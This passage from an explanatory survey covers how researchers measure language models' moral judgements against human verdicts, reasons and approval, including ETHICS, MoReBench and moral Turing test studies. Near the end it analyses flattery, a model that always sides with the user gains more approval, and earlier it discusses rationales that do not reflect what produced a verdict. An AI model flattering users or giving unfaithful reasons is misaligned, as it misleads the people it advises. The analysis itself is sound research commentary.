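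Researchers need individual answers, not only national averages, to capture the spread within a country. They can then compare the model's answers with each country's full distribution, using a measure such as total variation. With several answers from each person, they could also tell whether an AMCE of 0.5 comes from a population that mostly agrees or from two groups that disagree.

A model's distance from human judgements is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from each other. Suppose that, by the distance over nine preferences, two random halves of one country's respondents are 0.1 apart and two typical countries are 0.3 apart. A model that is 0.15 from the United States and 0.35 from Japan judges much as an American sample would. A model that is 0.6 from the United States and 0.7 from Japan is further from both countries than they are from each other, so calling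 it "Western" would obscure how much it differs from both. The Moral Machine data are public, so anyone could calculate these baselines for the 130 countries and check whether GPT-4, at 0.6 from the worldwide average, is within the range of human societies or well outside it.

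## Agreement in the reasons given

Two people can condemn the sister for different reasons, one because she promised her brother the money and the other because he once paid her rent. If she had in fact promised nothing, only the first person would acquit her. Similarly, a model that agrees with most people on one case may disagree with them on the next if its reasons differ from theirs. Comparing verdicts does not show when this will happen, so some researchers also compare rationales.

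### Two measures for sets of reasons

When annotators tick reasons on a list, researchers can compare two annotators by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of reasons that both ticked divided by the number that at least one of them ticked:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a person condemns the sister for breaking a promise and for ingratitude, and a model condemns her for breaking a promise, harming her brother and showing him disrespect. They share one of the four reasons given between them, so the overlap is 0.25. The overlap is 1 if they tick exactly the same reasons and 0 if they share none. A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree. If the person ticks only the promise and the model ticks the promise and ingratitude, the overlap is 0.5, even though the model's reasons include the person's.

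The second measure compares the overall mix of reasons. *Deviation* is the average gap between category shares:

deviation = (1/|R|) × Σ |P_model(r) − P_people(r)|.

R is the list of reasons, |R| is its length, and P(r) is the share of all ticks that go to reason r. If people's ticks split 40/30/20/10 between promises, gratitude, harm and respect, and a model's split 20/20/30/30, the gaps are 20, 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the deviation is their mean, 15 points.

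A model can have a deviation of 0 and still give different reasons from people in every case. If people cite a promise in the first of two cases and harm in the second, and the model does the reverse, the overall shares match but the overlap is 0 in both cases. Deviations from lists of different lengths are also not comparable, because the largest possible deviation is 2/|R|, which is 50 points with four reasons and 20 with ten.

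### Bad excuses and stolen cars

Machidon used both measures on 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of its five parts, choosing items that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than wording or practicality. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Seven models did the same task: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2, two of Google's open Gemma models, and two GaMS models (Slovene-centred versions of Gemma). Majority agreement ranged from 0.785 for the smaller Gemma to 0.889 for Claude, and the top three models were within 0.006 of one another.

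In three of the five parts, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. For everyday cases, if they called an act wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. For duties, they judged whether an excuse was reasonable and then gave it one of four labels: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For justice, they said whether somebody deserved a certain treatment, or whether the case was about partiality.

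In one item about duties, a driver is asked whether he should pay cash at the toll booth and replies that he needn't, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators labelled it irrelevant, presumably because a thief still owes the toll, while every model labelled it morally wrong. In a less serious example, somebody declines to walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators labelled this excuse irrelevant, but several models labelled it morally wrong.

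The same shift appears across the items on duties. People's most common label was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the leading models' was "morally wrong", at 57.0%. People therefore chose "morally wrong" at most 37.9% of the time, at least 19 points less often than the models. Machidon calls this moral overreach, in which the models respond to the moral charge of the whole scene instead of the narrower question of whether the excuse cancels the duty.

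The differences were smaller on everyday cases. Harm was the most common reason for both people (41.3% of ticks) and the leading models (34.7%). The models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), and promises and truthfulness less often. The paper's conclusion lists harm among the grounds that models emphasise more than people do, but on everyday cases people cited it more often.

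### How far people differ from one another

Machidon concludes that models often reach the same verdicts as people but for different moral reasons. Testing this requires knowing how often two people give the same moral reasons.

| | Two people | Person and model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties, principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
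| Duties, label for the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice, reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

*Agreement on reasons, from Machidon. The first two rows are Jaccard overlaps and the last two are rates of identical choices.*

The overlap of 0.350 between people and models is not far below the 0.420 between two people. In all four rows, a person agrees with a model 83 to 89% as much as with another person. Chance agreement inflates these ratios somewhat. If two judges each picked a single principle at random on everyday cases, at the rates just given, they would match about a fifth of the time, mostly on harm. Above that chance level, a person agrees with a model roughly 70% as much as with another person. On the other hand, the five annotators share a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group would probably agree less among themselves. The figures for people and models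 pool all seven models, so they do not show how close the leading three are.

The claim that models and people generally have different grounds is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The excess of "morally wrong" labels remains after the comparison, however. Ordinary variation between annotators would not produce such a consistent shift in one direction, and different verdicts are unlikely to explain it, because the leading models matched the majority on 88 to 94% of these items. Labelling may still partly explain it, because "morally wrong" could describe the excuse, the theft or the failure to pay, and with only five annotators, one or two people's reading of the label could change the human share considerably.

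The leading models also remain similar to one another. Their overlap on everyday cases is 0.687, far above the human figure. This fits the narrow range of values in the rationales that Russo and colleagues collected. Three leading chatbots asked why an act is wrong will give fewer distinct reasons than three people, even three people from the same region.

Two other findings are less secure. On duties, people cited promises more than any other principle (26.9%), and models cited them much less. But annotators gave principles for these items only when they treated the excuse as a moral matter, and models treated excuses that way far more often. The two sets of principles therefore come from different mixtures of cases, so the shares could differ even if people and models agreed about every case that both treated as moral. On justice, the leading models chose "not deserved" slightly more often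 than "deserved" (46% against 44%), while people preferred "deserved" (52% against 37%). Much of this difference could follow from different verdicts. For example, annotators thought it reasonable for a lorry dealer to expect good word of mouth from a satisfied customer, and the leading models did not. Comparing only items with matching verdicts would remove this problem.

Machidon also finds that, across models, agreement on verdicts poorly predicts agreement on reasons. Gemini has nearly the same majority agreement as Claude but a clearly higher deviation. Seven models are too few to establish this, and the deviations average over lists of different lengths, but the contrast between Gemini and Claude is a good reason to report both majority agreement and deviation.

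### Scoring against an expert's checklist

Researchers can also compare a model's reasons with what experts say a good answer should consider, rather than with the reasons annotators ticked. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about 59% of them the model advises a person, and in 41% it decides for itself as an autonomous system. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote a checklist, or *rubric*, for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed it. The rubrics have 23 criteria on average and 23,018 in all. They cover five aspects: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing the considerations against one another, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice.

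Each criterion has a weight of 1 to 3 points, positive if a good answer does it and negative if a good answer avoids it. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether the answer meets each criterion. Meeting a positive criterion raises the score and meeting a negative one lowers it, on a scale from 0 for an answer that does everything wrong to 100 for one that does everything right. A rubric for the sister might give 3 points for considering the brother's help with her rent, 3 for asking whether she promised, 2 for weighing the cost against her savings, 2 for suggesting a next step, and -3 for advising her to lie to him. An answer that covers the rent and the savings and doesn't suggest lying gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of the 13 available points, or 62%.

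The rubrics reward reasons rather than a particular conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite decisions in 30 of the cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within what chance would produce. However, the judge's F1 score against experts' decisions was 76 out of 100 in its worst category, so individual scores contain a fair amount of error.

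For the main results, the judge scored the models' *thinking traces*, the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Across 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a post for Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, illustrates the gap with an AI chess tutor. Pupils rely on the tutor's suggestions and stop thinking for themselves, but they could lose an important tournament if it withdrew its help. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the tutor might hinder learning but did not pursue the point. GPT-5-mini named the conflict between learning and winning and proposed adjusting the amount of help.

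The gap between 81% and 48% is weaker evidence than it appears. An empty response would meet every criterion that only requires not saying something harmful, but it would fail any criterion that requires weighing considerations. If many of the harm criteria are of the first kind, models get credit on them just for leaving harmful statements out.

Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same company, and scores hardly correlated with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The researchers suggest that larger models may reason without writing down every step. They also report a length-corrected score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the number of characters in a model's average trace. This penalises long traces heavily. A 3,000-character trace that scores 60 drops to 20, while a 1,000-character trace that scores 30 stays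 at 30, although it covers half as much.

A separate set of 150 cases tests whether models can reason within a named moral theory. They did best with Kant's ethics of duty (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse with Aristotle's ethics of virtue (58.0%) and Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. The researchers suspect that the first two theories are more common in the academic literature or that training favours them. Another possibility is that experts wrote stricter rubrics for the other two theories. Researchers could rule this out only by having people answer the same cases.

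### Are the models or the rubrics at fault?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results reflect the test more than the models. They first object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and no sensible essay mentions everything that might matter. So they gave models the philosophers' task of writing a checklist. The same judge then decided whether the model's checklist included the moral point of each human criterion.

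| | Checklist | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

*Share of the human rubrics that models covered in 100 cases, from Zhu and Lazar.*

The leading models clearly know most of what the philosophers thought worth mentioning. But Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scores within eight points of the best model. Either very small models know nearly as much about morals as philosophers do, or a long list of sensible points will meet most criteria when the judge is lenient. Scoring each checklist against the human rubric for a *different* dilemma would help to distinguish these explanations. If a list still scored 60% or 70%, much of its original score would be due to general points that fit many dilemmas.

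Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared on only one side. In 100 cases chosen to favour the human side, 11 models' checklists had 5,748 considerations that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' had 2,542 that the models' lacked, a ratio of 2.26. Nearly half of the models' extra points concern practical wisdom or framing, for example that an answer should link its reasoning to its conclusion or present the dilemma evenly. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra content may not count as moral consideration. GPT-5.4 helped decide what was unique to each side and also had by far the highest ratio, 4.44, so the result needs a check with another judge.

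Their strongest objection is to the wording of the human criteria. The rubric instructions required each criterion to cover one thing and to fit most good answers, whatever their line of argument. Many criteria did not meet these requirements. Some required two things at once, such as a solution that is both suitable and humane, or an answer that both raises a consideration and explains its effect on the whole argument. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point about the same answer, the judge found the human one met 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% of human criteria that it considered too specific and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

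Some rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet. The rewritten test also separates models poorly. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. The original wording hardly separated them either (69.7 and 73.0). The rewriting shows that a score of 70 partly reflects how demanding the criteria are, and that both 70 and 89 are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

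Zhu and Lazar say that no human comparison exists for the essay task, so nobody can tell whether 60% is above or below human level. The 30 cases in *MoReBench* for which experts wrote good arguments come close to one. Those arguments scored 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1. The models' traces satisfied about 53% of the criteria on average, when the five aspects are weighted by their number of criteria, so the typical model did about as well as the experts. However, the formula printed in *MoReBench* runs from −1 to 1 and does not match the description of the score. If the researchers used it as printed, 0.53 corresponds to roughly 76% of the points, and the experts were well ahead of the traces but only slightly ahead of the essays that Zhu and Lazar scored.

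The choice between scoring traces and scoring essays probably explains more of the dispute than either side acknowledges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied only about a third of the criteria, close to the lowest result in the original study. Its essays ranked first among the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar scored, with 75.1. The companies behind models such as Gemini and GPT-5 show only a summary of the trace, and a short summary will omit most of the content that a rubric covers. Even a full trace consists of working notes. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 32.3% for helpful guidance. In one trace, it wrote that it should give a balanced analysis, which is a plan for the advice rather than the advice itself.

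So the original low scores do not show that models overlook what philosophers notice. The reply leaves open whether models weigh considerations well, since a checklist demonstrates only knowledge of what matters. Zhu and Lazar concede that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the considerations before it.

### Finding the moral facts in a messy story

Both sides of that dispute use dilemmas that have already been tidied up. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) suspected that whoever tidies a dilemma has already done much of the moral reasoning. The paper's extended version (2025) lists how a typical test case reveals the answer. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a forced choice. Readers also assume that whatever a short text mentions must be important.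 In the sister's story, a sentence about the rent her brother paid is a strong hint that the rent counts. If she told the story over dinner, she might mention the rent among irrelevant details such as his landlord's name and the colour of his sofa.

Kilov and colleagues tested five skills: picking out the facts that matter (called *moral sensitivity*), judging how important each fact is, saying why it matters, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and 22 lay people answered questions on all five. Other lay people then saw two answers to the same case and chose the better one for each skill.

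A standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such choices into a strength β for each competitor:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

Lay people's answers have β = 0 by definition. A model's answers beat them 58% of the time if its β is 0.33, and 41% of the time if its β is −0.35.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets to compare six models with lay people on five skills. Models did significantly better in 13 of the 30 comparisons and significantly worse in none. GPT-4o did best, outperforming lay people on four of the five skills, and its advantage of 0.33 in picking out the relevant facts was the largest in any comparison.

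For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases from unpublished stories, using neutral language and mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They replaced the first experiment's 590 assessors with 586 new ones and added professional philosophers as competitors. This time three models were significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were level with lay people on this measure. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the facts, though Gemini was better at noticing missing information. No model differed from lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

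Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. The results did reverse in the second experiment, but it differed from the first in more than noise. Its cases were new to the models, while the first set may have been in their training data. Different people wrote the lay answers, and since every β is relative to those answers, a better group of writers would have lowered every model's result. Most assessors lived in the United States or Canada in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second.

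In the first experiment, the researchers also selected the best of four to six people's answers to each case, but used each model's first attempt. Because the models were compared with the best human answer to each case and not a typical one, their success on the published cases is more impressive and their failure on the new ones is less serious.

The philosophers did no better than lay people on any skill. Expertise may add little in everyday dilemmas, but lay assessors may also fail to recognise a better moral analysis, in which case the ranking reflects what persuades them. About 73% of assessors agreed on the winner of a typical comparison, which shows that they shared standards but not that those standards were good.

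### Do irrelevant details change what a model notices?

A cleaner test gives a model the same case with and without the noise. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues did this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), using 1,000 generated cases and eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reasoned that a model that picks out the right facts should pick out the same ones after a change that makes no moral difference. The test needs no human answers and no AI judge, which would itself need to have the moral sensitivity being tested.

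The researchers added noise by putting a short emotional or neutral story before the case, writing irrelevant details into it, or placing it after an unrelated chat. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions. Using software like Wu and Piper's for comparing morals, the researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged these similarities.

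Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for answers to two unrelated cases. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, often fell to about that lower level, so the measure can detect failure. However, the number of features a model listed changed significantly in most conditions. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues infer that noise affects how finely models divide up their answers more than it affects the content. They present this as a more optimistic result than those of the earlier experiments.

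They warn that stability is not enough, because a model that gave the same stock answer to every case would be perfectly stable. Their comparison partly guards against this, since such a model would also give identical answers to unrelated cases and so show no gap between the two figures. All eight models showed a gap of at least 0.16.

A harder problem is that the average can hide the loss of a decisive fact. Suppose a model lists five features of the sister's story, and noise makes it leave out the promise. If the other four reappear with a similarity of 0.9 and the closest match for the promise is an unrelated feature at 0.6, the average is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84, well within the range that counts as stable, even though the promise may decide the case. Comparing the noisy answers with a second answer to the *clean* case would be more informative, because it would show how much of the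 missing similarity is ordinary rewording.

The test also does not cover verdicts. Zhu and Lazar cite a finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional text can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The July test took its emotional stories from the same source. Both results can hold if a sad story changes how much weight a model gives each consideration but not which considerations it lists. Similarly, a judge in a bad mood may cite the usual factors but pass a harsher sentence.

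### When the stated reason is not the real one

All these comparisons rely on what models write, but a model can write a good reason that had no influence on its verdict. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the verdict. Machidon, like Russo and colleagues, had models give the verdict before the reasons. Unless a model reasoned beforehand, the reasons it wrote could not have influenced the verdict, and at best the same process inside the model produced both.

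Giving reasons before the verdict does not guarantee that they are faithful either. The model still has the whole prompt when it decides, so the order of the options or the answer the user seems to want can influence the verdict without appearing in the reasons. *MoReBench* cites several studies in which thinking traces did not match the computation behind an answer, but still regards traces as informative on hard problems, where a model has to write down intermediate steps to use them. Handoko and colleagues warn that summaries of traces can smooth over a messy or illogical train of thought.

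The benchmark's own data give only weak evidence that models with better traces also give better final answers. On the length-corrected score, the correlation between the two across 14 models was 0.47, which was not statistically significant. Without the length correction, it was 0.21. The correction rewards brevity in both the trace and the answer, so some models being brief throughout could alone produce part of the higher figure.

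A better test of faithfulness is to change the alleged cause. If a model condemns the sister in 80% of runs and cites her promise, a researcher can delete the promise and ask again. A fall to 30% would suggest that the promise mattered. If the rate stays at 78%, the promise contributed little, unless the rent her brother paid is enough to condemn her on its own. To check for that, the researcher would have to delete each fact separately and both together. The reverse test changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and checks whether the verdict changes without the rationale mentioning it.

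People's explanations are not always faithful either, so Machidon calls rationales "expressed moral grounds" and does not claim that they caused the verdicts. But the paper also warns that models with different grounds may generalise differently to new cases, which follows only if the stated grounds cause the verdicts. To find out, a researcher would have to test the models on new cases. For example, if a model cites disrespect where people cite broken promises, the researcher could check whether it also judges differently from people when a promise is broken without disrespect.

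Reasons that don't reflect how a model reached its judgement can still affect the people who read them. A reader told that the sister was wrong because she broke a promise may take more care to keep the next one, while a reader told only that she was disrespectful may refuse more politely.

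## Human approval of AI moral answers

An *approval* study shows people a model's finished answer and asks whether they endorse it, prefer it to another answer, or think a machine wrote it. Approving of an answer is different from agreeing with its verdict. Someone who condemns the sister may still find a defence of her thoughtful, and someone who sides with her may dislike a lecture that reaches the same verdict.

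### Two moral Turing tests

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if judges cannot tell which is which. Allen and colleagues proposed a *moral Turing test*, which limits the questions to morality. If a model passes, these particular judges could not distinguish its answers from those of these particular human authors. The answers need not be good. Copying people's prejudices and spelling mistakes would help a model pass, and giving noticeably better answers than people do could make it fail.

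To deal with this last problem, Allen and colleagues suggested a *comparative* version. Judges say which answer is more moral, and the model passes if its answers do at least as well as the human ones. The result depends on who wrote the human answers, since students are easier to beat than a professional ethicist, and on who the judges are. If most judges overlook the sister's promise to pay, they may prefer an answer that leaves it out.

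### Students against GPT-4

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed to be the first systematic trial of both versions. They used ten acts, five harmful (such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint) and five that only broke a convention (such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral). Sixty-eight philosophy students explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best explanation for each act. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer to the same question.

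A sample of 286 US adults then compared the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written half of the answers. On each of ten qualities, they chose one answer or stated no preference. GPT-4's average lead (pairs won minus pairs lost) was 2.96 for intelligence, 2.40 for rationality, 2.10 for agreement, 1.54 for trustworthiness and 1.17 for virtue. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

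GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, even though the selection of answers favoured the students. The paper reports a large effect, but the statistic used mostly reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, and the preference itself was modest. If nobody had stated "no preference", a lead of 2.10 would mean that participants agreed more with GPT-4 on about six pairs and with the student on about four.

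Next, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. They answered correctly about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. Their data offer little support for this, because participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the harmful acts but identified it slightly less often on them (70% of the time, against 73% for the breaches of convention). When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

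A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. This is plausible because GPT-4's answers were 25% longer on average, and its biggest leads were for intelligence and rationality, which a formal style can suggest without better moral judgement. In the pair that Aharoni and colleagues print as an example, both answers condemn the armed robbery, so any preference must come from the reasons or the wording. The student writes that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 refers to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

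Style is unlikely to have helped GPT-4 equally across all cases, however, since its lead was larger on harmful acts than on breaches of convention. The researchers had also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". They acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer what an author means partly from word choice.

### An advice columnist against GPT-4o

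*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. Appiah is a stronger standard for moral advice than student authors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier experiment, 501 US adults also preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to those of other Americans.

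The differences were small, and Dillion and colleagues describe GPT-4o's advice as only "slightly more" moral than Appiah's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, later compared GPT-4 with Appiah on 20 of his columns, all published after the model's release. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. When participants weren't told who wrote the advice, they found GPT-4's more useful in 53.7% of choices. On a seven-point scale, its lead was 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

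Meincke and colleagues also ran a pilot study that included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. These experts preferred GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of choices, but only 11 experts made these choices. The confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, which is compatible with a clear preference for either author.

Even a larger lead would be evidence only of how advice comes across to readers. In a preprint quoted by Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues claimed that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title refers more cautiously to *perceived* expertise. Readers of an advice column can say which reply they find more thoughtful but may not notice a consideration that both replies omit, which is one reason other researchers use expert rubrics.

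### When people think a machine answered

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how approval of an answer depends on who wrote it and who readers think wrote it. They used 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. "Impersonal" dilemmas involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. "Personal" dilemmas involved direct harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

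Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, each run 30 times, gave a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for every scenario. One of the models was text-davinci-003, whose ratings had correlated at .95 with people's. Both models, like people, accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations among people and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. Since acceptance rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, a difference of 12.11 standard deviations means that the model's answers hardly varied between runs.

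Then 230 new participants judged about 46 answers each. For every answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They received a small payment for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when telling people's answers from text-davinci-002's, and 71% of the time when telling people's answers from text-davinci-003's.

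Participants agreed more with human answers on the non-moral scenarios, about equally with human and model answers on the impersonal dilemmas, and more with model answers on the personal ones. Yet for all three kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues describe this as a paradox in which people prefer the models' justifications but deny the models credit for them.

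The paradox is less clear when the two models are considered separately. On personal dilemmas, participants clearly preferred text-davinci-003's answers to people's, but who they believed had written an answer hardly affected their agreement with it. With text-davinci-002, that belief had a strong effect, but participants showed no clear preference for the model's answers. So on personal dilemmas, the two findings that make up the paradox come from different models and different groups of participants.

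Because participants decided for themselves whether a machine had written an answer, it is also unclear whether they disagreed with it because they thought it was machine-written, or thought so because they disagreed. Words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest a cost-benefit calculation, were associated with disagreement. In answers that the researchers had rewritten to sound human, participants also took such words as a sign of AI.

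Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the authors' identities. GPT-4's share of choices fell from 53.7% with hidden authors to 46.8% with disclosed ones. They call the drop *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform well. The usefulness ratings suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because the label "human expert" may have helped Appiah more than the label "AI" hurt GPT-4. Disclosure raised Appiah's estimated average rating from 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered GPT-4's from 5.05 to 4.90, though GPT-4's change was not statistically significant.

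Another group, who had not seen any advice, were asked whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in only 27.4% of cases, compared with 46.8% among people who had seen the advice. Reading the advice may have changed people's minds, but part of the difference could come from the question, since people who saw the advice were asked which reply was more useful. Ratings of an adviser may not predict its influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much in everyday dilemmas.

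### How approval can rise while agreement falls

A model can gain approval by giving the same verdict every time. Similarly, in the sister case, always guessing "acceptable" predicted individual commenters better than guessing each verdict as often as humans gave it. If 65% of people reject pushing the man off the bridge, a model that always rejects it agrees with a random participant 65% of the time, while human authors who are split 65 to 35 agree with one about 55% of the time. The model's approval could therefore be about 10 points higher than the human authors', even though its rejection rate is 35 points above the human rate.

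This may explain part of the preference that Garcia and colleagues found. Participants clearly preferred only text-davinci-003, which was the more consistent model and rejected personal harm more often than people did. The preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), described the models as much more willing than people to accept such harm for the greater good, and suggested that participants preferred their deliberative reasoning. The published version corrects the description of the models but keeps the suggestion about reasoning. If participants shared the models' verdict more often, the quality of the reasoning may not have mattered.

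Wording can also raise approval without changing the verdict. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder reports could explain some but not all of its higher ratings. Garcia and colleagues found that the word "murder" was associated with agreement, but an answer that uses it probably also rejects the killing, so people may have been agreeing with the verdict rather than responding to the word.

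People who judge a model's answers one at a time can miss contradictions between them. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when rewording a dilemma doesn't change its logic. A model might answer "no" both when the sister asks whether refusing was wrong and when she asks whether it was acceptable. Each answer could come with a considerate explanation, so a reader who saw only one could reasonably approve of it.

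Flattery is probably the greatest risk in actual use. Suppose that 100 people describe a conflict, and that most readers side with the writer in 60 cases and against the writer in 40. Model A always gives the readers' verdict, and Model B always sides with the writer. If writers approve of 90% of the answers that support them and 40% of those that don't, the results are:

| | Agreement with readers' majority | Approval by writers |
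|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% |

A developer who chose between the models by user approval would pick Model B. The studies in this section could not detect this, because their participants judged scenarios or other people's problems and had nothing to gain from the verdict. In the experiment that HealthDay reported, people discussed themselves with flattering chatbots and became more convinced that they were right.

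### Separating style, source and verdict

To separate style from content, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Garcia and colleagues had a model rewrite text-davinci-002's justifications in fewer than 120 characters, with simple words and occasional spelling mistakes. Participants showed no preference for the model's rewritten answers to personal dilemmas, but they had shown no clear preference for the originals either. Cutting a justification to 120 characters can also remove reasons as well as polish.

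Varying style and reasons separately would work better. An editor could rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style, giving four versions including the originals. If readers preferred GPT-4's style regardless of whose reasons they read, the reply to Aharoni and colleagues would be right. The imitation of Appiah controls for style less completely, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

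Hiding the source prevents labels from affecting the ratings, but participants who know that some answers come from an AI can still guess which ones. Aharoni and colleagues handled this well by collecting all the quality ratings before mentioning a chatbot. Only seven of the 286 participants had suspected a non-human author.

Rating verdicts and justifications separately shows which one people agree with. Garcia and colleagues asked for both ratings but averaged them, so an answer scores 1 if a participant agrees with both parts, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither. If 70% agree with a model's verdicts and 40% with its justifications, it scores 0.55. A model with the figures reversed gets the same score, even though most participants disagree with its verdicts. Reporting the two ratings separately would show whether text-davinci-003's advantage came from its verdicts.

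An average can also hide the views of a minority of participants. When the author was hidden in the study by Meincke and colleagues, the estimated variation between people implies that about two thirds of participants would choose GPT-4's advice between 38% and 70% of the time on a typical dilemma. Some people therefore tended to prefer the columnist, although participants overall slightly favoured GPT-4. Aharoni and colleagues recorded participants' politics, age and education, but reported only how these related to detecting the AI, not to preferring its answers.

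Neither they nor Garcia and colleagues report approval separately for participants who disagreed with most others about the act. Garcia and colleagues' data would allow it, because anyone who disagrees with a "yes" verdict presumably thinks the answer is "no". Researchers could identify the participants who would push the man off the bridge and check whether they ever approve of a justification for leaving him there. If they do, even people who reject the justification's conclusion see some merit in it. If only people who already agreed with the verdict approve, a high approval rating mostly measures how popular the verdict is.

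## Whether matching human judgement is the right standard

Nearly every measure described so far scores a model against people's verdicts, reasons or approval. A model could do well on all of them and still give bad moral advice if the people it matches are mistaken. Where a question has no single right answer, it is unclear why matching the most popular answer would make a model better.

### The argument from reasonable disagreement

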